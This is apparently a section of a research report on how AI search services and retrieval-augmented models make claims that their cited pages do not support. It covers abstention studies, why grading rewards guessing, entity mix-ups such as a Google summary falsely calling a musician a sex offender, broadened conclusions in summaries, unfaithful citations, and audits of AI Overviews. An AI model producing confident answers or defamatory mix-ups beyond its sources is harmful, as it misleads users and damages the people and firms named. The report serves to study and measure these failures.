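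People used this definition to label 115 pairs of questions and contexts. The researchers had made the set hard by adding closely related text that didn't settle the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model given the definition and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Joren and colleagues then used the model to label three larger sets of questions.

For the 52 human-labelled cases with insufficient context, the models responded as follows:

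| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

There are too few cases for the order of the models to mean much, but every model gave wrong answers where it should have abstained. The answers in the "Correct" column usually go beyond the pages too, because the pages don't settle these questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered half of the questions, rightly or wrongly, even though the pages didn't contain enough information.

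Supplying pages also made models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without pages and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.1% to 52%. GPT-4o barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes a model more confident. Part of the drop is desirable, though. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about recent or changing facts, and the pages were sufficient for 77.4% of those questions. A model that abstained only when the pages were insufficient would have abstained on about 23%. Models' behavior when the pages were insufficient is stronger evidence.

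In the larger sets, the best models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the pages contained some of the facts needed and the model supplied the rest. One question asked which role an actress had played in a television series. The context identified the actress but not the role, so the role had to come from the model's memory. An operator that blocked every such answer would lose many correct ones. That is a good reason to let a model use its memory, but a much weaker one when the missing fact is an accusation against a company.

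### Why training and grading favour an answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow a pattern, such as spelling, and a model can learn the pattern. Others are arbitrary, such as birthdays, and a model can only get them from texts that state them. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *S* the set of questions whose answer appears exactly once among them. The share of such facts is the singleton rate:

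sr = |*S*| / *N*

Under the paper's assumptions, the share of arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data sets an approximate minimum for a pretrained model's error rate on such facts, minus some terms that are usually small. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text it learned from poorly.

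Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit but could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with errors.

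They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from guessing is positive only if *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 60% confidence, a model would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by guessing, so abstaining would be better.

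Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, which may add to the pressure to fill gaps. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A convincing made-up answer can then earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

The argument about rare facts applies less to a system with retrieved pages, because a page can supply a birthday that the model never learned. It still applies to whatever the pages leave out, such as a small publisher's legal history, the kind of fact that training texts mention once or never. The argument about grading applies almost unchanged. Kalai and colleagues point out that it holds for any language model, and that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds no clear answer.

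The incentive to make claims beyond the sources may be even stronger than the incentive to make false statements, because a test that checks only correctness gives full marks for a true answer that no page supports. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model can answer many of the questions in tests of retrieval systems from memory alone. On those questions, a model can ignore the retrieved pages without losing marks.

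The account also fits the Alder Press answer less well because the model didn't have to choose between a guess and "I don't know". It had material from Page A and could have stopped there. Adding a detail to a long answer risks an error and, if the whole answer is graded strictly, brings no certain gain. Hu and colleagues' finding about words that follow from earlier words seems to explain the fine better.

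Kalai and colleagues also don't measure how much guessing the scoring causes. The models in Joren and colleagues' table abstained on at least half of the questions, so they had learned to abstain to some degree. Training a model to abstain more reliably is difficult. Joren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them. In the version where those 400 examples had insufficient context, abstentions on a set of multi-step questions fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2% after it, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on the normal answers alone had removed abstentions completely, so the 400 examples helped a little, but the rest of the training outweighed them.

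### Newer models and search products

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2023 and 2024. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested 16 open models, including some recent ones, with between 90 million and 32 billion parameters. They replaced the names in 2,391 questions and their documents with invented ones, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came in three versions, each with five documents. In the first, a document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to give it. In the second, no document did, and the model was supposed to refuse. In the third, two documents gave conflicting answers, and the model was supposed to report the conflict.

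Most models did little better than chance, which was 33%, even with prompts that told them when to refuse. The smaller ones tended to answer every time. Qwen3.5-27B responded correctly in 35% to 50% of cases, depending on the prompt. When Huq and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states from one of its layers, the classifier identified the right response 91% of the time. The model therefore had information about whether the documents were sufficient before it started writing, but didn't reliably use it. The gap may be somewhat smaller than the scores indicate, because the scoring looked for set phrases of refusal or conflict and could miss a refusal worded differently.

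Some larger models had the opposite fault. OLMo-3.1-32B refused in 97% of the cases without an answer, averaged over four prompts, but it answered only 41% of the answerable questions correctly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the only reasoning model in the test, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 94% on the cases without an answer and 66% on the answerable ones, but only 58% on those with conflicting documents. Reasoning didn't remove the problem in this model, though one model is too few to judge what reasoning does in general.

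None of these studies examined the inside of a model that runs a public search service. Measuring attention heads and feed-forward layers requires access to the model's parameters, which companies such as Google don't publish for their main models. Li and colleagues repeated their sentence-removal test on a model with 80 billion parameters, Qwen3-Next-80B, and it again outperformed the older methods. *InterpDetect* (2025) found that signals from a model with 0.6 billion parameters helped to detect hallucinations by larger ones, but this doesn't establish that the larger models work the same way inside. Dassen and colleagues found that correct citations in their 3-billion-parameter model coincided with attention and feed-forward updates that pointed in similar directions, while in their 8-billion-parameter model the two updates carried separate information. Because the pattern differed between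 two small models of the same family, it can't be assumed to hold for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

The evidence about behaviour comes from models closer to those in the products. Joren and colleagues tested commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them sometimes answered when the passages they were given lacked the necessary information. But the passages were fixed, the tests left out the ranking, special training and filtering that a search service adds, and companies have since replaced those models. An operator could run the sentence-removal test on its own system if it had stored the prompt and the answer, but Alder Press can't, because it has neither the prompt nor the model's parameters.

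## How rewording and joining pages creates new claims

The fine in the Alder Press answer was on neither page. The claim about phone calls is a different kind of error. Page B does describe a firm that bills businesses for directory entries after phone calls, and only the name in the answer is wrong. A model can therefore go beyond its sources without adding any fact from its memory.

### Entity mix-ups

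An entity mix-up attaches a fact about one person or company to another with a similar name or context. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested how models handle pages about different entities that share a name. They took the names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different things a name can refer to, and had language models write questions with a different answer for each entity. For example, "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" has two answers, because Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The collection has 36,098 such questions.

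Five models received up to five passages per question, each labelled with its page title, and were told to use only the supplied text. A complete answer names every entity and gives each its own fact. A merged answer gives several facts without making clear which entity each belongs to. Llama-2-7B, for example, wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again from October 19, 1829, to July 4, 1838". Both sets of dates are in the passages, but they belong to two different senators named Grundy, so the claim that one senator served both terms is new.

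| Model | Complete answers | Merged answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27% | 21% |
| Llama-2-13B | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 20% |

Most of the other answers left out at least one entity, or gave a single fact without making clear which entity it described. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the share of GPT-4's answers that were complete to 59% and cut the share that were merged to 13%.

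On average, at least 84% of the words in the models' answers came from the passages, so the models invented little. Their answers contained 77% to 86% of the words of the correct answer when they were given one passage, but only 39% to 63% when they were given several. Lee and colleagues read 600 answers and found none that swapped the facts outright, for example by giving Felix's dates to Joseph and Joseph's to Felix. The most common error was leaving out the part of the name that tells the two apart.

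*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) made the task more like a web search. Its dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 questions with an average of 5.5 passages each. Some passages are about different entities with the same name, some are irrelevant, and in some the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A response passed only if it included every valid answer and no false ones. With all the passages in one prompt, Llama-3.3-70B passed on 32.6% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini on 25% and Qwen2.5-72B on 20.6%.

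Wang and colleagues also ran a test without false or irrelevant passages, in which one valid answer had a single supporting passage and the other had up to three. Llama-3.3-70B's score dropped by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, which the researchers attribute to the model favouring the better-documented answer and suppressing the other. A small publisher is at a disadvantage if most pages about an "Alder" concern Alder Register. However, these scores don't show how often facts are attached to the wrong entity, because a response also fails if it leaves out a valid answer. Scores on *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a later test with ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, have the same limitation.

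Newer models rarely confuse two people when given a full description of each. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), recent models had to decide which of two scientists fitted an ambiguous description. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of eight set-ups and were wrong at most 3.4% of the time in the other two. But the scientists had different names, and search services often give models short extracts instead of full profiles.

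Claim 3 of the Alder Press answer was produced by ordinary steps alone. The search for "Alder billing scam" found Page B, and the extract left out the firm's full name. The prompt then contained a question about Alder Press and a passage about a firm identified only as Alder. The model took the subject of its sentence from the question and the rest from the passage. Labelling each extract with its page title might have helped, but the passages in *AmbigDocs* had such labels and the models still merged them.

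In 2025, a First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because a Google AI summary falsely described him as a sex offender. The summary had combined his biography with that of another man with the same last name, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac has since sued Google, as the OECD noted in *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). The Munich case in a later section also centres on a mix-up.

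### Lost qualifiers

A paraphrase can keep the right subject and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they summarised, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

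| Change | In the abstract | In a model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a general statement | In patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin in preventing clots after these operations. |
| From past to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more early heartbeats per day. | Coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats. |
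| From description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease. | Patients with heart disease should consider the Mediterranean diet as a preferred approach. |

For the 100 medical abstracts, they counted the summaries by newer models that broadened a conclusion when the abstract had not. They tried a plain request for a summary and one that also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

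| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word, is more practical. At the lowest setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at the common setting of 0.7.

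Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is a demanding comparison for the models, since a university press office might well have exaggerated more than the digest's writers did.

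The percentages probably overstate how often a careful reader would object. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening, but many readers would accept it as a paraphrase. In one of the more serious cases, an abstract concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, and omitted the weekly dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

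Even claim 2 of the Alder Press answer leaves out a number. Page A describes two customers whose magazines came late, which became "Customers report late deliveries" in the answer. The claim passes the "according to" test on an ordinary reading, but someone who doesn't open the link may imagine dozens of complaints. Page A would not support the stronger claim "Alder Press delivers late".

Words such as "perhaps" and "may" are qualifiers too, and search answers contain fewer of them than answers written without search. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent 11,000 real queries to several systems. Tentative words made up 2.5% of the text that GPT-4o-mini wrote without search, 1.5% of what it wrote with search, and 1.0% of the text in Google's AI Overviews. Words of certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.5% in AI Overviews, although Huang and colleagues describe the change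 as a loss of hedging while confident language stays. Part of the change may be due to a terser style. The study also compared one system's wording with another's, so it can't show whether the model removed hedges that were in the source pages.

### False wholes from true parts

An answer can imply a claim that its source doesn't support, even when the source supports every sentence. Suppose a page reports that customers complained about late magazines in 2021 and that Alder Press changed its distributor in 2022. An answer might read, "Alder Press changed its distributor. Customers complained about late magazines." The page supports both sentences, and with a link to it, each would get full marks for citation recall and precision. But the reader will conclude that the new distributor caused the delays, when the change was more likely meant to fix them.

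Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie. They started with 1,303 correct summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program changed their order, and the model then wrote a new text that presented the events as if they had happened in the new order. In one example, Mike was violent before Amy left him and went out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

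To control how far each new order departs from the original, the researchers counted inversions, the pairs of events that have changed places. For *n* events,

*D* = inversions / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

*D* is the share of event pairs whose order is reversed, so it is 0 for the original order and 1 for the exact reverse. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives *D* = 0.1. That falls in the range 0.05 to 0.15, which is the hardest of the four levels because the false version differs least from the true one. People checked 200 of the rearranged texts and found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

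Automatic checkers mostly failed to tell these texts from the correct summaries. The best checker, GPT-4o-mini comparing the whole text with the source, had an average AUC of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each one, scored 0.50 with the same model. Each fact was still true, so it had almost nothing to detect. Any standard that judges claims one at a time has this weakness, including the one this report has used so far.

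MontageLie measures whether checkers notice false stories assembled from true statements. It does not measure how often search services write such stories, and its texts are deliberate fabrications. A model can also construct such a story from what it reads. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) calls a model's unsupported synthesis of truthful fragments "narrative overfitting".

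The order of the claims in the Alder Press answer has a similar effect. The claim about bills after phone calls comes just before the claim about a fine, so most readers would assume that the fine was for the bills, although no sentence in the answer makes that connection. If Alder Press complained only about the individual sentences, it would miss this implied connection, which is the most damaging part.

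### Leading questions

A question such as "Is Alder Press a scam?" influences the searches and is also part of the prompt when the model writes the answer. "Why was Alder Press fined?" assumes there was a fine. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) argues that chatbots tend to answer as if such a premise were true, unless their developers have designed them to challenge doubtful premises.

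The evidence is mixed on whether AI search services' answers lean the way the question does. Two studies from 2024, by Li and Sinnamon and by Venkit and colleagues, reported that they do. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, object that Venkit and colleagues didn't study this effect specifically, and that Li and Sinnamon didn't hold the topic and the type of question constant. Without that control, negative questions may get negative answers simply because people ask them about bad things.

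Their own audit covered 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. They prepared positive, neutral and negative queries, and people judged the tone of the resulting AI Overviews. With topic and question type held constant, they found no evidence that the answer's tone followed the question's. This study is better controlled, and it tested Google's actual product. But Google has stricter quality rules for health information, and many pages cover what is safe in pregnancy. For a question about an obscure publisher, there may be only two relevant pages, so the wording could matter more.

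In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues found that AI search services often gave one-sided and very confident answers to questions that people disagree about. "Deep research" modes, which run many searches to write a long report, were less overconfident but still one-sided. An answer can be one-sided without taking the user's side, so this finding doesn't show whether the services side with their users. Sharma and colleagues studied the users and found, according to *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), that conversational search can lead them to more one-sided information than ordinary search does, especially when the system reinforces what they already think.

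The wording of a query also affects whether an AI answer appears. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Someone who types "Alder Press" may therefore see only links, while someone who suspects a scam and asks about it is more likely to get an AI answer.

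### Headings that ask for missing content

Search answers often follow a template, with headings such as "Common complaints" and "What you should do". Once the model has written "What you should do", it is likely to add advice even though Page A contains none, just as it was likely to add a fine after "dubious practices". The advice could come from the model's training, or from Page B, where the law firm might recommend not paying the bills. That is sensible for a business that Alder Register has called, but in an answer about Alder Press it would tell subscribers not to pay for magazines they had ordered.

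None of these studies tested headings directly. The closest evidence is Peters and Chin-Yee's count of recommendations. When asked simply for a summary, the four older models turned a description into a recommendation in 1.5% to 3% of their summaries and did the reverse in 2% to 5%, so they had no strong tendency to add advice when the request didn't call for it. These results may not apply when a heading calls for advice. An operator could test the heading's effect by running the same questions and pages with and without it.

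### Why a link can appear under the wrong sentence

A link can fail because the page doesn't support the sentence, or because the page supports it but had no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate these faults. For a set *A* of retrieved documents, they call a citation of document *a* for statement *s* faithful if

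1. *a* is in *A*,
2. *a* supports *s*, and
3. *a* causally affected *s*.

A citation that meets the second condition is correct, whether or not it meets the third. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | The page shaped the sentence | The page did not shape the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports it** | "Customers report late deliveries", taken from Page A and linked to it | A fine that the model wrote from memory, linked to a newspaper report that a later search found |
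| **The page doesn't support it** | "It bills businesses after phone calls", taken from Page B and linked to it | "Berlin is the capital of Germany", written from memory and linked to a page about Berlin's nightlife |

Wallat and colleagues regard links that a service adds after the model writes its answer as unfaithful by design. The later search may find a page that the model used, but the link doesn't show that the model used it. Citations that the model writes itself may be faithful, and the researchers ran an experiment to test whether they were.

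The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real search questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They ran the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered passage for that phrase. It should not, because the added phrase alone doesn't support any claim.

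| Passage that received the phrase | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random one | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model often cited a passage on the right subject just because it contained the right words. Wallat and colleagues' abstract reports this for "up to 57% of the citations", but the figure is the share of altered passages that the model cited in a test designed to prompt such citations, not the share of bad citations in ordinary answers. The passage that had originally supported the phrase was still in the prompt, so the model may have taken its answer from there and added a needless second citation. The experiment is good evidence that matching words make a model more likely to cite a passage, and weaker evidence that the answers came from memory.

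Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what happens inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, when it either adds a citation or leaves it out. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and told it to cite the supplied document only if the document was relevant. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with a random statement of the same form. After the answer "Kampala", the model could either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. They measured the model's tendency to cite as the difference between the scores of these two tokens.

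To find the parts responsible, they copied the internal values of one component from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. The effect of a patch is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where "clean" is the preference with the relevant document and "corrupted" the preference with the random one. If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 1, the score is 3/6 = 0.5, so that component alone restores half of the difference.

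No single component controlled whether the model cited the document. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head usually recovered only 10% to 30%. The process began with the name in the question. After an early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, the model's representation of "Uganda" in the question indicated that the document had mentioned it. Changing only that representation switched the citation on or off. The representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected it to if the model cited a page because it took the answer from there.

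They conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow matching of names. Their evidence would be stronger if they had included a document about Uganda that didn't name its capital, since their random statements differed from the relevant ones in both subject and answer. They also didn't trace how the model produced the answer itself, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. If the finding holds for larger models, though, it would help explain claim 3. A passage that repeats "Alder" could be cited in an answer about Alder Press because the name matches.

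Van Dort and Heuss also changed how the model cited by adjusting some of its components. Making the components that favour citations 20% stronger restored over 90% of the missing citations, and making the relevant components 40% weaker removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. When each question came with several documents, the model cited exactly the right set for only 0.1% of 6,808 questions, and for 2.4% after the adjustment. Some answers missed only because of their format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using brackets.

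A cruder failure is a link to a page that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of such links at 4.8% for eight models with web search and 10.7% for two deep research agents. Readers can discover a nonexistent page by clicking the link and an unsupportive page by reading it, but they can't tell from reading a supportive page whether it influenced the sentence that cites it.

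Whether Page B shaped claim 3 or the model wrote it from memory matters a great deal to Alder Press, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true. If Page B shaped the claim, Alder Press could ask the law firm to write "Alder Register" in full in every paragraph, and the next answer might change. If the model wrote the sentence from memory and the service found a page for it afterwards, correcting the page might remove the link but not the sentence.

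## How often answers go beyond their sources

Several audits have asked AI search services questions and checked the answers against the pages shown beside them. The share of unsupported claims they found ranged from about one in ten to nearly all, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the auditors counted and how.

### Correct answers that lack support

The best-known figure is that Google's AI Overviews are correct about 91% of the time. It comes from a study that Oumi, a start-up that makes models for checking claims, ran at the request of The New York Times. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's test set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions. It sent the questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++,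 to check whether the cited sources supported every claim in the overview.

*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the newspaper's report, gives the results in the first two rows below, based on 4,326 searches in each round. The third row is calculated by multiplication.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without full support | 37% | 56% |
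| Correct and fully supported, as a share of all answers | 54% | 40% |

Oumi's own figure for the last cell is 39%. Counted by claim, the sources supported 67% of what the Gemini 3 overviews said.

The 91% covers only the answer to the question asked. An overview that gives the right year for a museum's opening but adds a wrong detail about its founder would still count as correct. Oumi checked whether sources supported the additional details, but not whether those details were true.

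One of the wrong answers still had some support in its sources. The overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was inexact and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

Oddly, the answers became more accurate while their sources supported them less often. Oumi notes that others have seen more hallucinations in models that reason before they answer. Another possible explanation is that the newer model learned more facts in training and so relies less on the pages. The study tested neither explanation.

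The 56% figure probably overstates how often overviews go beyond the pages they cite. Many of Google's links point to a particular passage, and Oumi compared each overview only with those passages, the page titles and the addresses. A claim counted as unsupported even if the next paragraph on the page supported it. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have had access to more of each page, or to pages the overview doesn't list. Oumi also excluded overviews if any of their links didn't lead to a passage it could find. It checked its judge, HallOumi, by hand on only 25 accurate overviews, and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

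Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on a corrected version that Google built. That reply addresses the errors, but not whether the questions resemble what people search for.

The newspaper also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. This figure appears to come from applying the 9% error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, which gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour. But many searches produce no AI Overview. Xu and colleagues found one for 13.7% of trending queries. At that rate, the number would be about 7 million, which would still be too high if people's questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

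### Trending searches and health questions

Xu and colleagues got a much lower rate from more ordinary searches. They checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI Overviews that Google produced for trending queries in March and April 2026. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, and 11.0% failed:

| Reason for failing | Share of all claims | Example |
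|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (It only flies past.) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. (One page says 2023.) |

The last row is debatable, because one of the pages does support the claim. Without it, the rate is 9.6%.

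The true rate could be lower still. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, although AI Overviews often cite them. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in an overview that cited one, the total would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The figures on weather forecast pages had also often changed by the time the researchers copied them. But the true rate might instead be higher, because the program that split overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts in a hand-checked sample, and nobody checked those for support.

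The newest of these audits found far less support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations, and 96.4% of them produced an AI Overview. The public version of HallOumi rated 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the linked pages.

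HallOumi was stricter than human coders. They disagreed on 19 of 100 sampled statements, and in 16 of those the humans had found support where HallOumi had not. Correcting for this raises the estimated share of supported statements to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). One statement that both rejected was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

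A further 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no link. We can use this to estimate citation recall, the share of claims that their citations support. HallOumi could check 12,175 statements with links, but couldn't settle another 2,618 because a page was unreadable. A further 4,996 had no link. Applying the corrected rate to the statements it could check gives about 6,900 supported statements out of 19,789, or 35%. If the pages supported every unsettled statement, recall would be 48%.

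Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 94.8% of the health claims in their data. The gap between this figure and 56.7% is too large to be explained by five months of changes to Google's product alone. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, which answered popular searches. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often included several details about a patient. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Agnoli and colleagues got similar results when they kept only single questions of up to 44 words. The studies also used different judges and different evidence. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked for it on the pages linked to the statement.

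Overviews with better-supported statements did not score measurably higher on the doctors' criteria for medical accuracy, and overviews without links scored about the same as the rest. The presence of links therefore doesn't tell a reader that the medical advice is better. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer largely from its training, or that Google may add the links afterwards, but their data can't distinguish these explanations from others.

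All these tests took place before Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode in November 2026, and none of them covered AI Mode.

### News, medicine, law and deep research

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists judge the answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

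They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three had them in 15% to 24%.

The 31% includes answers that gave no sources, and a single serious fault was enough for an answer to count, so it isn't a rate of claims that go beyond the sources. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own pages where possible, which a user wouldn't normally type. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they compete with these services for readers and want regulators to act. Their findings on quotations are harder to dispute, because anyone can compare a quotation with its source. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems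 with the quotations, including altered wording and invented statements.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a checking program called SourceCheckup and uses it to test seven models on 800 common medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers weren't fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. Doctors' independent assessments supported the program's results.

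The widest range comes from DeepTRACE, an audit in which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to search services and deep research modes in August 2025. More than half were debate questions, many of them leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Experts in several fields contributed the rest. For each statement relevant to the question, the researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether any source listed with the answer supported it.

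| Service | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% |
| You.com and Perplexity, ordinary search | 23% to 47% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 58.9% |
| You.com, deep research | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% |

The highest figures need caution. In the same audit, 58% of the citations in Perplexity's deep research answers were accurate. Those answers had about six citations each, so three or four per answer should have been accurate, yet the average answer had less than one supported relevant statement. Both figures can hold only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 had classed as irrelevant. The judge's verdicts on support also agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62), and about 15% of the source pages were unreadable, so any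 support on those pages went uncounted.

GPT-5's deep research mode had a low rate of unsupported statements even though it wrote by far the longest answers, averaging 142 statements. Long answers therefore don't have to be poorly supported.

Researchers at Stanford tested AI tools for legal research in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 34% of answers, depending on the tool. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools made these errors even though they searched professional legal databases, but the test used models that are now old.

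The usual baseline is the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, in which people judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The estimate of 35% to 48% for health overviews in September 2026 is lower, but that doesn't show a decline, because the questions were harder and a program did most of the judging.

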